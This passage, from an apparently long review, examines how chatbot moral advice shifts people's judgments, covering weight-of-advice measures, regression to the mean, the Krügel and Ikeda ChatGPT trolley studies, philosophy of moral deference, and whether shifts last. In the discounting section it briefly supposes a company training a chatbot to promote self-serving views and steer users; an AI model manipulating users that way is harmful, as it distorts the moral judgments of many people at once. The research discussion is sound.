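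A short scale can also lead to advice that opposes people's initial judgments. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, children rated faces and then saw invented group ratings that differed from their own by at least 3 points. The group rating could be lower only if the child's rating was at least 4, and higher only if it was 5 or less. The advice therefore tended to be lower when the child's rating was high and higher when it was low.

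### A group that answers twice without advice

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed how convincing the false effect can look. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, they told the student that a black box on the screen hid a group's average rating. Thirty minutes later, the students rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that the students had conformed to the hidden ratings. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen adjusted for the first ratings.

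Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, measured how much of a real effect remains. They randomly assigned 54 women to rate 180 faces twice, either seeing a group's rating right after each of their own first-round ratings or never seeing any. The second group is a control arm. In that group, a face that someone had rated 1 point above her own average dropped by 0.374 points the next time. Schnuerch and colleagues used this figure to correct the other group's ratings:

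corrected change = observed change + 0.374 × (first rating − person's average rating)

Suppose a woman whose average rating is 3 rates a face 5, sees that the group gave it 3, and later rates it 4. Her rating changed by −1, but noise alone would produce a change of about −0.75, so the group's opinion accounts for only −0.25. Correcting for this regression to the mean lowered the average conformity score across participants, which is based on the correlation between the group's disagreement and the person's later change, from 0.235 to 0.100. More than half of the apparent conformity was therefore regression to the mean, but some of it was real.

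Yu and Chen's simpler adjustment, adding the first rating to the regression, doesn't work when a chatbot gives everyone the same advice. The advice distance is then a fixed number minus the first rating, so the regression can't separate their effects. A control arm can separate them, and it also reveals changes that affect everyone. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants judged sacrificial dilemmas twice without advice and found the utilitarian solutions less acceptable the second time. If a chatbot had advised them against sacrificing anyone, this drift would have looked like an effect of the advice without a control arm for comparison.

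If all participants receive the same advice or advice at a fixed distance, researchers can calculate a corrected weight from group averages:

weight = (average F with advice − average F in the control arm) / (average A − average I)

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, the chatbot recommends 80, and the final averages are 59 with advice and 53 without. The uncorrected weight is 9 / 30 = 0.30, and the corrected one is 6 / 30 = 0.20. The advice has to be far from the starting average, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

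### Other reasons to move or stay put

Asking people to judge the same case twice without advice measures noise and drift. But a conversation with a chatbot also gives people time to think, a hint about the study's purpose and sometimes a number. Separating these effects requires additional comparison groups.

| Possible cause | Effect on the weight | Group that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| More time to think | Could raise or lower it | Writes down its own reasons for as long as the chat would last |
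| Guessing what the researchers want | Usually raises it | Gets the advice, but hears that the researchers expect people to keep their first answers |
| Anchoring on the number | Raises it | Sees the same number, described as random |
| Reluctance to contradict a first answer | Lowers it | Gets the advice without answering first |

A second chance to answer has little effect by itself. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice or go back, and people went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Having to explain an answer may have more effect. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several people changed their minds about what should count in allocating kidneys while giving their reasons, two of them about whether a patient's dependents matter. A chatbot that asks a reader to explain her view of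 the accountant could therefore change it before offering any advice. A study could replace the writing group with a group that talks to a chatbot that asks questions but takes no side.

Participants may also move toward the advice because they think they are supposed to. Treffenstädt describes a theory that judges and advisors have an unspoken contract, in which the advisor helps and expects the judge to make some use of that help. In most experiments, moving toward the advice is the only way to show appreciation. People may feel less obliged to a chatbot, but they still know that researchers will read their answers. In *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021), participants imagined being a recruiter and read that nobody would ever learn whether the recruiter followed the advice. This precaution doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers still saw what the participants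 chose.

Studies of moral advice provide only indirect evidence of such compliance. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study moved away from advice with absurd reasons, so they didn't simply follow any advice they were shown. But they may have guessed that the researchers expected them to reject nonsense.

Anchoring is a pull toward any number a person has just considered, and it affects even serious judgments by professionals. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals gave sentences closer to a number they had rolled with dice. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* reviews an experiment in which judges awarded damages for a serious injury. Judges who first ruled on whether the claim met a $75,000 minimum awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others.

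The weight of advice can't distinguish anchoring from taking advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* uses it to measure anchoring and interprets a mean weight of about 0.54 among doctors assessing cancer risk as a moderate anchoring effect, but those doctors may have had good reasons to trust the system. Hütter and Fiedler, in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, tried to separate the two by describing the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight but still moved toward them. The strength of anchoring also varies. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found that it disappeared in two of their four studies, both of which departed from the usual procedure. Oleksa's chatbot recommended a number on the slider, so anchoring could explain some of the movement. Anchoring is less of a concern when a chatbot only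 names an action.

Recording a first answer reduces movement if people dislike contradicting themselves. Yaniv et al. (2012) studied the influence of prior opinions by letting only some participants form their own estimates of the calories in foods. That doesn't isolate the effect of recording an answer, because people can hold an opinion without stating it to a researcher. Hennig and Rebholz's experiment comes closer to isolating that effect. Both majorities still influenced people who had recorded a first answer, so recording one does not prevent moral judgments from changing.

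### Asking only after the advice

Another approach is to skip the first judgment and randomly assign people to opposite advice. The two groups should start with similar opinions and give equally noisy answers, so any systematic difference between their answers comes from the advice. Regression to the mean can't create a difference, because the experimenter doesn't choose anyone's advice based on an earlier answer. Demand effects and anchoring could still contribute to the difference.

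Krügel and colleagues used this design in March 2021. In the first of three experiments, 633 people chose between a friend and a stranger, for example as a recruiter who thought the stranger was better qualified. They received advice from either an impartial person or an invented algorithm that supposedly imitated impartial people. On a scale from 0 to 100, groups given opposite advice differed by 13 points when it came from the algorithm and 16 when it came from the person, a gap well within chance. In later experiments, people also followed an algorithm that supposedly imitated convicted criminals, but ignored advice from a convict.

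*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) is the best-known study of ChatGPT's moral advice. On December 14, 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. A week later, they showed the answers to US residents, who then judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley dilemma. Half of the experimental conditions attributed the answer to ChatGPT and half to an unnamed moral advisor.

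The advice changed judgments in both dilemmas and with either label. In May 2023, the same team tested whether ChatGPT's arguments caused the change. They reused two of the December 2022 answers, with and without the sentences that gave reasons, and analyzed 1,269 people's judgments of the footbridge dilemma (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*).

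| Advice on the footbridge dilemma | Approved of pushing, if advised to push | Approved of pushing, if advised not to | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| December 2022, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| May 2023, ChatGPT with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023, ChatGPT without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| May 2023, moral advisor with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
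| May 2023, moral advisor without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Giving reasons made the advice seem more plausible but did not make it more influential. For ChatGPT, the 95% interval for the extra effect of reasons, calculated from the published percentages, runs from about −25 to 3 percentage points, so reasons are unlikely to have added much influence. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reported a similar result for a non-moral decision. Adding a rationale from an AI model made no detectable difference to how closely 400 people followed the model's recommendation on a pension portfolio.

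Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a painful choice and find reasons for it afterwards. People who followed advice that included reasons rated its plausibility 4.3 out of 6 when they thought ChatGPT had written it and 3.8 when they thought a moral advisor had, although the text was the same. But people could easily supply the missing argument themselves, as in Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma.

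### Why the footbridge results disagree

These effects are very large for a few sentences of text, and other researchers have not found similar ones. In Wolff's fourth study, the final answers of people given opposite advice on the footbridge dilemma would have differed by only about 11 percentage points, assuming nobody switched after advice that supported their choice.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also reports a different result, from 1,925 people in Japan. In January 2024, 111 of them answered without advice; 51% approved of diverting the trolley (the switch dilemma) and 23% approved of pushing the man (the footbridge dilemma). In February, the other 1,814 each received advice on one of four questions, written by GPT-4 but presented as either ChatGPT's or an expert's. The advice changed judgments of the switch dilemma in both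 directions but had no detectable effect on the footbridge dilemma (p = 0.31). It also affected non-moral choices, such as whether to take 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year, though advice to take the money now did not affect that choice when it was presented as ChatGPT's.

Ikeda attributes the contrast with the earlier study to the group that received no advice, which showed where opinion stood beforehand. That group can't explain the contrast, because a 38-point gap between people given opposite advice would be visible without it. Ikeda's comparison with no advice is also weaker than the comparison between people given opposite advice, because the 111 people who received no advice came from a separate sample and answered all four questions along with many variations, while everyone else answered one question.

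Differences in culture or in the wording of the advice may have contributed, and so may the choice of whom to analyze. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people for their ChatGPT study but kept only the 767 (41%) who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. They had planned this in advance, and it makes sense for studying people who read carefully. But people who remember the advice may also be more influenced by it, in which case the exclusions exaggerate the effect. The exclusions can also undo the random assignment if one kind of advice is easier to remember. In the May 2023 experiment, 681 of those who passed the same checks had received advice to push and 588 had received advice not to. If both were equally likely at the start, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 experiments.

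Ikeda analyzed all 1,814 people. If those who failed such checks would have ignored the advice completely, including them would shrink a 38-point gap to about 16 points. Ikeda would probably have detected even a 16-point gap with this sample, so exclusions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The use of old models is less of a problem for these comparisons than for predictions about current chatbots. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up their second ChatGPT experiment, ChatGPT reliably recognized the trolley dilemma and declined to take a side.

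### Do people know that the advice moved them?

In the December 2022 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought this was true of other participants. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate ChatGPT's influence on them.

The 80% figure doesn't by itself show that participants underestimated the influence of ChatGPT's advice. On the footbridge dilemma, the groups given opposite advice differed by 38 percentage points, so at least 38% of people would have answered differently under the opposite advice. Without advice, each of these people would have given one of the two answers, and only about half of them were assigned the advice that changed it. The advice therefore changed the answers of at least 19% of participants, which is close to the 20% who admitted being influenced.

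The stronger evidence comes from what people said they would have answered without advice. If they had known how the advice affected them, these imagined answers should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they differed with the advice almost as much as the real answers did. The difference between groups was detectably smaller for the imagined answers in only one of the four comparisons, the one for the moral advisor's advice on the footbridge dilemma. People may not have noticed the influence, or they may have wanted to appear consistent with the answer they had just given.

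This also weakens Ikeda's results on who is most susceptible. Ikeda counted people as influenced if their answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice. People who often worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to be counted as influenced, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. People who worry more may be easier to influence, or they may be more willing to admit that they would have answered differently.

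### What each design can estimate

| Design | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| Before and after, with advice for everyone | Each person's movement, whatever caused it |
| Before and after, with a control arm | The average movement that receiving the advice caused |
| After only, with random opposite advice | The difference between the two groups |
| After only, with a randomly assigned no-advice group as well | The average effect of each direction of advice |

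An after-only study can't measure how much weight each person gave the advice, and without a no-advice group it can't show whether advice moved judgments in both directions or only one. It also needs more people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points and noise has a standard deviation of 10, an after-only study needs about 2.5 times as many participants to measure an average effect as precisely as a before-and-after study with a control arm. But it avoids the risk that recording a first answer changes how people respond to advice. Researchers with the resources can combine the designs by asking a random half of participants for a first judgment.

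Even with a control arm, it is hard to measure how much advice influenced a particular person, because nobody can observe what she would have answered without it. Averaging over many questions helps, and Schnuerch and colleagues could calculate a corrected score for each woman because she had rated 180 faces twice. With 10 points of noise in each rating and advice 20 points away, a person's average weight over 180 questions would have a standard error of about 0.05. Over four moral dilemmas, it would be about 0.35, so a person whose true weight is 0 could easily appear to have moved a third of the way toward the chatbot's advice.

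## How much weight should moral advice get?

A careful study might show that a chatbot's advice moved people a fifth of the way toward its recommendation. To call that too little or too much, we would need to know how much weight the advice deserved. Researchers can calculate this for factual estimates but not for moral questions, and philosophers disagree about whether people should take moral advice on trust at all.

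### Why half is the benchmark for estimates

Psychologists usually treat 0.5 as the correct weight when judge and advisor are equally good. Suppose two people estimate the distance between two cities. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and one person's error tells you nothing about the other's. If each person's errors have variance V, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of

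(V + V) / 4 = V / 2

Averaging therefore halves the error variance. When one person is more accurate, that person's estimate should count for more. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the general rule:

best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight on the advice is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The final answer then has an error variance of 0.25² × 3 + 0.75² × 1 = 0.75. Adopting the advice outright would give an error variance of 1, so even a judge who is much less accurate than the advisor should give her own answer some weight.

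Giving advice more or less than the best weight can leave the judge with slightly more error than necessary, or much more. The table shows the error variance that remains after the advice, as a percentage of the judge's initial error variance.

| Weight on advice | Advisor's error variance is a third of the judge's | Equal | Advisor's is three times the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
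| 0.20 | 65% | 68% | 76% |
| 0.39 | 42% | 52% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 63% | 175% |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 300% |

Judges in judge-advisor experiments give advice an average weight of 0.39. When judge and advisor are equally good, that weight is nearly as good as an even split, but only if each judge compromises. If 61 of 100 judges ignore an equally good advisor and 39 adopt the advice, the mean weight is still 0.39 but their error variance doesn't fall. In experiments by Soll and Larrick that Bednarik and Schultze cite, judges picked one of the two answers instead of compromising in close to half of cases.

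The table also shows that low weights are safer when judges don't know exactly how good an advisor is, which is usually the case. A weight of 0.20 or 0.39 improves accuracy in all three columns, while a weight of 0.75 greatly reduces it if the advisor is less accurate than the judge.

### What moral questions lack

An error is the distance between a judgment and the correct answer. Moral questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can't measure either error variance in the formula.

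Without knowing those variances, we can't tell whether a weight reflects discounting or over-reliance. Oleksa's average weight of about 0.20 would be ideal if the chatbot's error variance were four times the participants'. It would be too low if the two were equally accurate. If the chatbot's error variance were nine times the participants', the best weight would be 0.10, and participants would have relied too much on the chatbot.

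Retest noise can't replace a measure of accuracy, because it measures only how consistent someone is. A chatbot that recommends 80 every time has no retest noise but could still be badly wrong.

A reader's errors and a chatbot's are also unlikely to be independent, because the two may share cultural assumptions and so err in the same direction. If two equally accurate judges have errors that correlate at 0.6, averaging their judgments leaves 80% of a single judge's error variance, compared with 50% if their errors were uncorrelated.

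A more serious problem arises when many people consult the same model. Suppose there is a correct answer, and 1,000 people miss it independently with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors nearly cancel, so the group's average typically misses by less than 1 point. If everyone then gives a weight of 0.5 to the same chatbot, which is as accurate as each of them, each person's typical error falls from 20 points to 14. But the group average's typical error rises to 10 points, because the chatbot's error is the same for everyone and can't cancel. If each person had consulted a different, equally accurate human, the group average would have become slightly more accurate. The best weight for one user may therefore be too high for a society where everyone asks the same model.

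### Moving toward people who disagree

Philosophers have asked how far people should move toward someone who disagrees, and their arguments don't require measuring anyone's errors. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that you should give an "epistemic peer's" conclusion the same weight as your own. An epistemic peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree.

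In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one friend is 70% confident that she is right. After many disagreements, she would have to conclude that she is the better judge, which would be absurd because she has learned only that they often disagree. He thinks the same reasoning applies to disagreements about other claims.

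He contrasts this with the "extra weight view," the view that you should move toward a peer but less than halfway, because your own judgment deserves extra weight. This would make egocentric discounting justified in principle. Some philosophers defend a similar position by arguing that people can't avoid basic trust in their own faculties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that such trust would also excuse a novice who ignores an expert.

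Other objections to equal weight concern the evidence. In Thomas Kelly's example, two peers look at evidence that supports only 30% confidence in a hypothesis. They misread it, reach 70% and 90%, and then split the difference at 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that 80% is now reasonable, since both badly misjudged the evidence. Defenders of equal weight answer that each had strong, though misleading, evidence from the other's opinion. Jennifer Lackey argues that people who were already highly justified in a belief should hardly change it, as when a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4. This exception could apply when a chatbot defends cruelty, but probably not when it takes a side on the close calls that researchers usually choose.

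Elga's equal weight view doesn't imply that a chatbot's moral advice should get a weight of 0.5, because the view applies only to advisers you count as peers. He notes that you might count someone as a peer in arithmetic but not on euthanasia. A reader who gives the chatbot a weight of 0.2 may accept the equal weight view and think the chatbot is a worse moral judge than she is.

The type of slider matters too. In a standard example, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The equal weight view requires them to take both answers about equally seriously, but not to believe that the share is $44. Likewise, if someone thinks a son should get 80% of an inheritance and a peer says 50%, this view gives her no reason to settle on 65%. She should become less sure of 80%, but a slider for dividing the money can't record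 that.

Splitting the difference makes more sense on a slider that measures confidence, but even there a weight of 0.5 isn't always right. Suppose a reader is 60% sure that the accountant should report her boss and a peer is 80% sure. If both started at 50% and then considered completely separate evidence, the reader should combine the two sets of evidence, which both favor reporting. The combined odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or about 86%, so the reader should move past the peer's 80%, giving the advice a weight of 1.3. If they relied on the same evidence, as people who read the same short story mostly do, a figure between 60% and 80% is more sensible.

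### Is it wrong to defer about morality?

Some philosophers think that moral deference is defective even when the advisor is right. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks whether you could decide that eating meat is permissible just because a trusted friend says so. She thinks a good moral agent should aim to understand why something is right, which includes being able to explain the reasons in your own words and apply them to similar cases. You usually can't learn to do this from a bare verdict. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but on Hills's account his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

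In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) objects to moral deference on grounds of character. As Hills describes his argument, a person who learns from someone else that she should help the needy may lack the feelings and motives of a generous person, and her new belief may not fit with the rest of her moral outlook. Howell still allows that deferring may almost always be the right choice when finding the answer yourself would be hard, because not deferring would carry a greater risk of acting wrongly.

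Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is any general problem with relying on moral advice. In one example, a couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the groum's wealthier parents to pay more toward a wedding. They ask a friend because they stand to gain from one answer and don't trust themselves to be impartial. Other people may also be better at spotting unfairness or bullying, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray. Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, goes further, arguing that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes obligatory because people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong.

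Sliwa's defense fits the wedding example better than the dilemmas in most experiments. She argues that people are uncomfortable taking advice on whether to eat meat because the question is so controversial that nobody can expect to find a reliable advisor. A controversial factual question would raise the same problem. Researchers tend to pick dilemmas that divide people, so they mostly study cases where even a defender of moral testimony has reservations.

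The two sides disagree less about conversations that include reasons. Hills accepts moral advice that the listener assesses critically, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can itself produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. For Hills, a reader who adopts the chatbot's number because she now grasps the argument may have done nothing wrong, while one who moves a tenth of the way just because the chatbot said so may have deferred. The weight of advice measures how far each reader moved but not why, so the first reader would score as far more dependent.

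The objection to deference might at least set an upper limit on the weight of advice that comes without reasons. In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz separates three responses to learning that someone disagrees: becoming less confident, suspending judgment and switching to the other person's belief. Hills has argued that disagreement alone shouldn't lead people to suspend judgment either. Fritz replies that Hills's reasons count only against switching. Someone who becomes slightly less confident can still understand and explain her view, and suspending judgment can help her avoid a false belief.

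On a slider where 50 means undecided, the weight at which influence becomes deference under Fritz's distinction depends on where the reader starts, so no single number marks it for everyone. Suppose the chatbot recommends 80 without giving reasons. A reader who starts at 30 becomes less confident with a weight of 0.2 (ending at 40), suspends judgment with a weight of 0.4 and switches sides with a weight of 0.6. A reader who starts at 45 switches sides with any weight above about 0.14.

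### Discounting as protection

People may also have good reason to discount advice if some advisors mislead them. Jaquiery tested this with computer simulations in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*. In each generation, 1,000 simulated agents made 60 decisions, combining their own estimates with other agents' advice. The more accurate agents were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited the weight they gave to advice, with occasional small mutations. In long runs, the population settled at a weight of 0.5 when all the advice was honest and as good as the agents' own estimates.

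In one version, advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. The population evolved to discount advice, and Jaquiery reports that misleading advice in only 0.6% to 0.9% of cases was enough to bring the weight down to between 0.2 and 0.3. In another version, simply making advice about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates had the same effect.

The direction of these results is convincing, but their sizes are doubtful. For advice with 30% more noise, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 1.3²) = 0.37. A similar calculation for the misleading advice, using the settings Jaquiery describes, gives about 0.48. Misleading advice would have to appear roughly 15% of the time to justify a weight of 0.25. The published percentages may contain a mistake, or something else in the simulation may have lowered the weights.

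In a third version, all the agents were honest and equally skilled on average, but some expressed themselves more confidently than others, and listeners interpreted advice as if everyone used the same scale they did. Discounting evolved here too. This version is especially relevant to chatbots because a reader who doesn't know whether a chatbot's "80" reflects strong conviction or just an emphatic style has a similar reason to be cautious.

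These simulations reward agents for getting close to a true value, so they can't show how much weight moral advice should get. The general argument for discounting advice doesn't require a true value, because a company could train a chatbot to promote views that serve its own interests whether or not morality has correct answers. But a fixed discount is weak protection against a consistent bias. If a chatbot's recommendations are always 40 points too high, a user who gives them a weight of 0.25 still ends up 10 points too high, as do millions of other users who give them the same weight.

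People can do better than a fixed discount by judging each advisor. In an experiment in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery asked 17 people to estimate the dates of events with help from two advisors. Jaquiery told them that one advisor would always give its best advice and that the other might sometimes mislead them, although a computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one.

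Both weights were probably too low, although against a benchmark of 0.5 the first looks like over-reliance and the second looks about right. Participants' first answers missed by 19 years on average and the advice missed by only 8, so the best weight was about 0.85 if the errors were independent and unbiased. Researchers could calculate this because historical events have known dates.

### Substitutes for a correct answer

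Even without a correct answer, researchers can check whether people respond to advice consistently and sensibly. For example, they can compare the weight people give an AI's advice with the weight they give the same advice from a human. Landes and colleagues did this and found no detectable difference in influence between advice labeled as AI and advice labeled as human. This comparison isolates the effect of the label, but it can't show that either weight is appropriate, because people may rely too much on both advisors or too little on both.

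Equal weights might not be the right goal, because a human friend may know the reader's circumstances and a chatbot may have a bias that affects all its users. Showing that two weights are similar also requires a large sample. In Landes and colleagues' first study, the 95% interval, calculated from the published statistics, includes differences between the labels of up to about 13 points, which is roughly as large as the effect of the advice.

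Another option is to test whether people give more weight to good reasons than to bad ones. This comes closer to what Hills cares about, and researchers don't need to know which action is right, though they do need to know which reasons are bad. That was easy with Landes and colleagues' absurd reasons, but rejecting a claim about sentient laptops takes very little judgment. People who read good reasons instead of none said they had rethought their answers more, but their answers hadn't moved detectably further.

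A better test would use persuasive arguments containing an error that researchers can verify. For the accountant, one version of the advice could describe the legal protection for whistleblowers correctly and another could misstate it. If readers who are able to check the law shift their judgments equally far whichever version they read, they are relying on the chatbot too uncritically, regardless of what the accountant ought to do. A difference between the versions would show that readers noticed the error, but they could still be giving too much weight to both.

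Researchers can also give opposite advice on the same dilemma. In Landes and colleagues' second study, altruistic and egoistic advice moved people in opposite directions from similar starting points. At least one group therefore moved away from the correct answer, wherever it lies. This shows how much a chatbot's owner could influence its users' answers. Each participant may still have been reasonable, because each saw only one side, and moving part of the way toward a single advisor can be sensible.

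To test individual readers, the experimenter has to show both sides to the same person and vary the order. Suppose a reader starts at 60 and gives each piece of advice a weight of 0.25. If she hears 80 and then 40, she goes to 65 and ends at 58.75. In the reverse order, she goes to 55 and ends at 61.25. The order shouldn't matter because the arguments are the same. The 2.5-point gap is therefore an inconsistency, and researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. A reader who ignores all advice would also pass this test, so it is useful only alongside a test of whether she moves when the argument is good.

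## Does a shifted judgment show a changed value?

Even if a well-controlled experiment shows that the chatbot's advice moved the reader from 60 to 65 on whether the accountant should report her boss, the reader's values may not have changed. A value is a general and fairly lasting priority, such as putting honesty above loyalty. It affects many judgments, and the slider records only one of them.

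She could have changed her rating for at least four reasons. She may have learned a new fact, that the law protects whistleblowers. She may have changed her verdict on this accountant without drawing any lesson for other cases. She may have adopted a general principle, that honesty matters more than loyalty to a boss. Or she may have moved the slider out of politeness. Her weight of advice is 0.25 in all four cases, but follow-up questions could help tell them apart.

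| What changed | Follow-up | What she would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Her view of the facts | Tell her that the law doesn't protect this accountant | Move back toward 60 |
| Her verdict on this case | Ask about a nurse whose mentor has been altering patient records | Answer as she would have without the chatbot |
| A general principle | Ask about the same nurse | Lean further toward reporting than she would have |
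| Nothing, she was being polite | Tell her that a coin toss decided which side the chatbot argued for, and let her answer anonymously | Move back toward 60 |

Each question needs a comparison group that never received the advice. Most people would be less inclined to favor reporting if they heard that the accountant had no legal protection, and nobody knows what this reader would have said about the nurse without the advice. The coin toss is also imperfect, because someone who had sincerely deferred to the chatbot would have good reason to move back toward their original judgment.

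Verdicts can change faster than values. Sixteen of the military cadets changed their answer after one recommendation and changed it back after the next, and it is hard to believe that their values changed twice in one sitting.

### Do the changes last?

If a shift lasts for weeks, politeness toward the chatbot is less likely to explain it. At least two experiments have tracked people's moral judgments for about two weeks after they talked to an AI.

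In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues asked people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In the five-minute persuasive conversations, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the control conversations, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven of the 53 participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

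| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Steered toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and grew stronger, but the further change over the two weeks was not significant in either direction. A bigger problem is that the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move extreme ratings the same way. The neutral row can't correct for this because it combines high and low first ratings, which drift in opposite directions.

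Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral cases into high and low first ratings. The high ratings held steady over the five-minute conversation but fell significantly over the following two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. They treat this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed. The immediate effect looks real, but it is unclear how much of it remained after two weeks, because part of the fall from 7.48 to 6.81 would probably have happened anyway.

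The evidence from Lyu and colleagues is stronger on this point because they randomly assigned people to a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. Over two weeks, the difference between the groups fell from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on the deontological score (about 60% remained) and from 0.98 to 0.73 on the utilitarian score (about 75% remained). Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay, which seems to understate the drop on the deontological score.

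They also infer that people had deeply internalized the chatbot's principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who decided after a discussion that an act was wrong can remember that verdict and repeat it two weeks later without having adopted any principle.

### Do they carry over to new cases?

Lyu and colleagues' scores come closer to measuring a principle than a single slider does, because they summarize a pattern across many answers. In ten of the 20 dilemmas, a harmful act produces a better overall outcome, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten, the benefits don't justify the harm, so both theories reject it. The standard calculation is

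U = share rejected when both theories reject the act − share rejected when they disagree

D = share rejected when they disagree / (1 − U)

where U is the utilitarian score and D the deontological one. Suppose a reader rejects 9 of the 10 acts that both theories reject and 5 of the 10 on which they disagree. Then U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If a utilitarian chatbot persuades her to reject only 3 of the disputed acts, U rises to 0.6 while D falls slightly, to 0.75.

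These scores still can't show whether she adopted a new principle or only changed a handful of verdicts, because the chatbot had discussed every dilemma with her. In their second study, Lyu and colleagues therefore added questions that the chatbot had not discussed. They assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot. Participants judged the 20 dilemmas and then rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and more government surveillance.

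People who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure than people who had not talked to a chatbot. People with higher deontological scores were less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues combine these two links into an indirect effect of the chatbot on policy opinions.

The first link is experimental, but the second is only a correlation. A religious person may have a high deontological score and oppose euthanasia whatever a chatbot says. Comparing the randomly assigned groups' average policy ratings directly would be more convincing.

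The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores but had no detectable indirect effect on views of any of the policies. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, since people who care mainly about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be. If they are right, a chatbot can change someone's principle without moving their verdicts in any consistent direction. The average shift on new cases would then be close to zero, even though a very general value had changed.

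Teng and colleagues provide a smaller test of carry-over, because participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. Conversations that made people see an act as less immoral did not reliably make them want less punishment for it. People may judge punishment on separate grounds, as Teng and colleagues argue, but the result fits a change in their verdict on the act better than a change in their broader moral outlook.

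Apparently, no experiment has yet tested how people judge new dilemmas some time after receiving moral advice from an AI. This is the most obvious gap in the evidence, and it would not be expensive to fill. Researchers who already bring participants back after two weeks would only need to add a few new dilemmas and a group that received no advice.

### Do they change what people do?

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether advice changes behavior when honesty costs money. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. A reported 1 was worth £0.50 and a reported 6 was worth £3, and one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports average 3.5, so a higher group average shows that some people lied.

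Another 367 people had written advice for or against honest reporting. The researchers trained GPT-J, a small open language model that is very weak by current standards, on these texts to write similar advice. Participants in eight groups each read one piece of advice. The groups differed in whether the advice favored honesty, whether an AI or a person had written it, and whether participants knew which. A ninth group read no advice. The table shows the groups that didn't know the source.

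| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19% |
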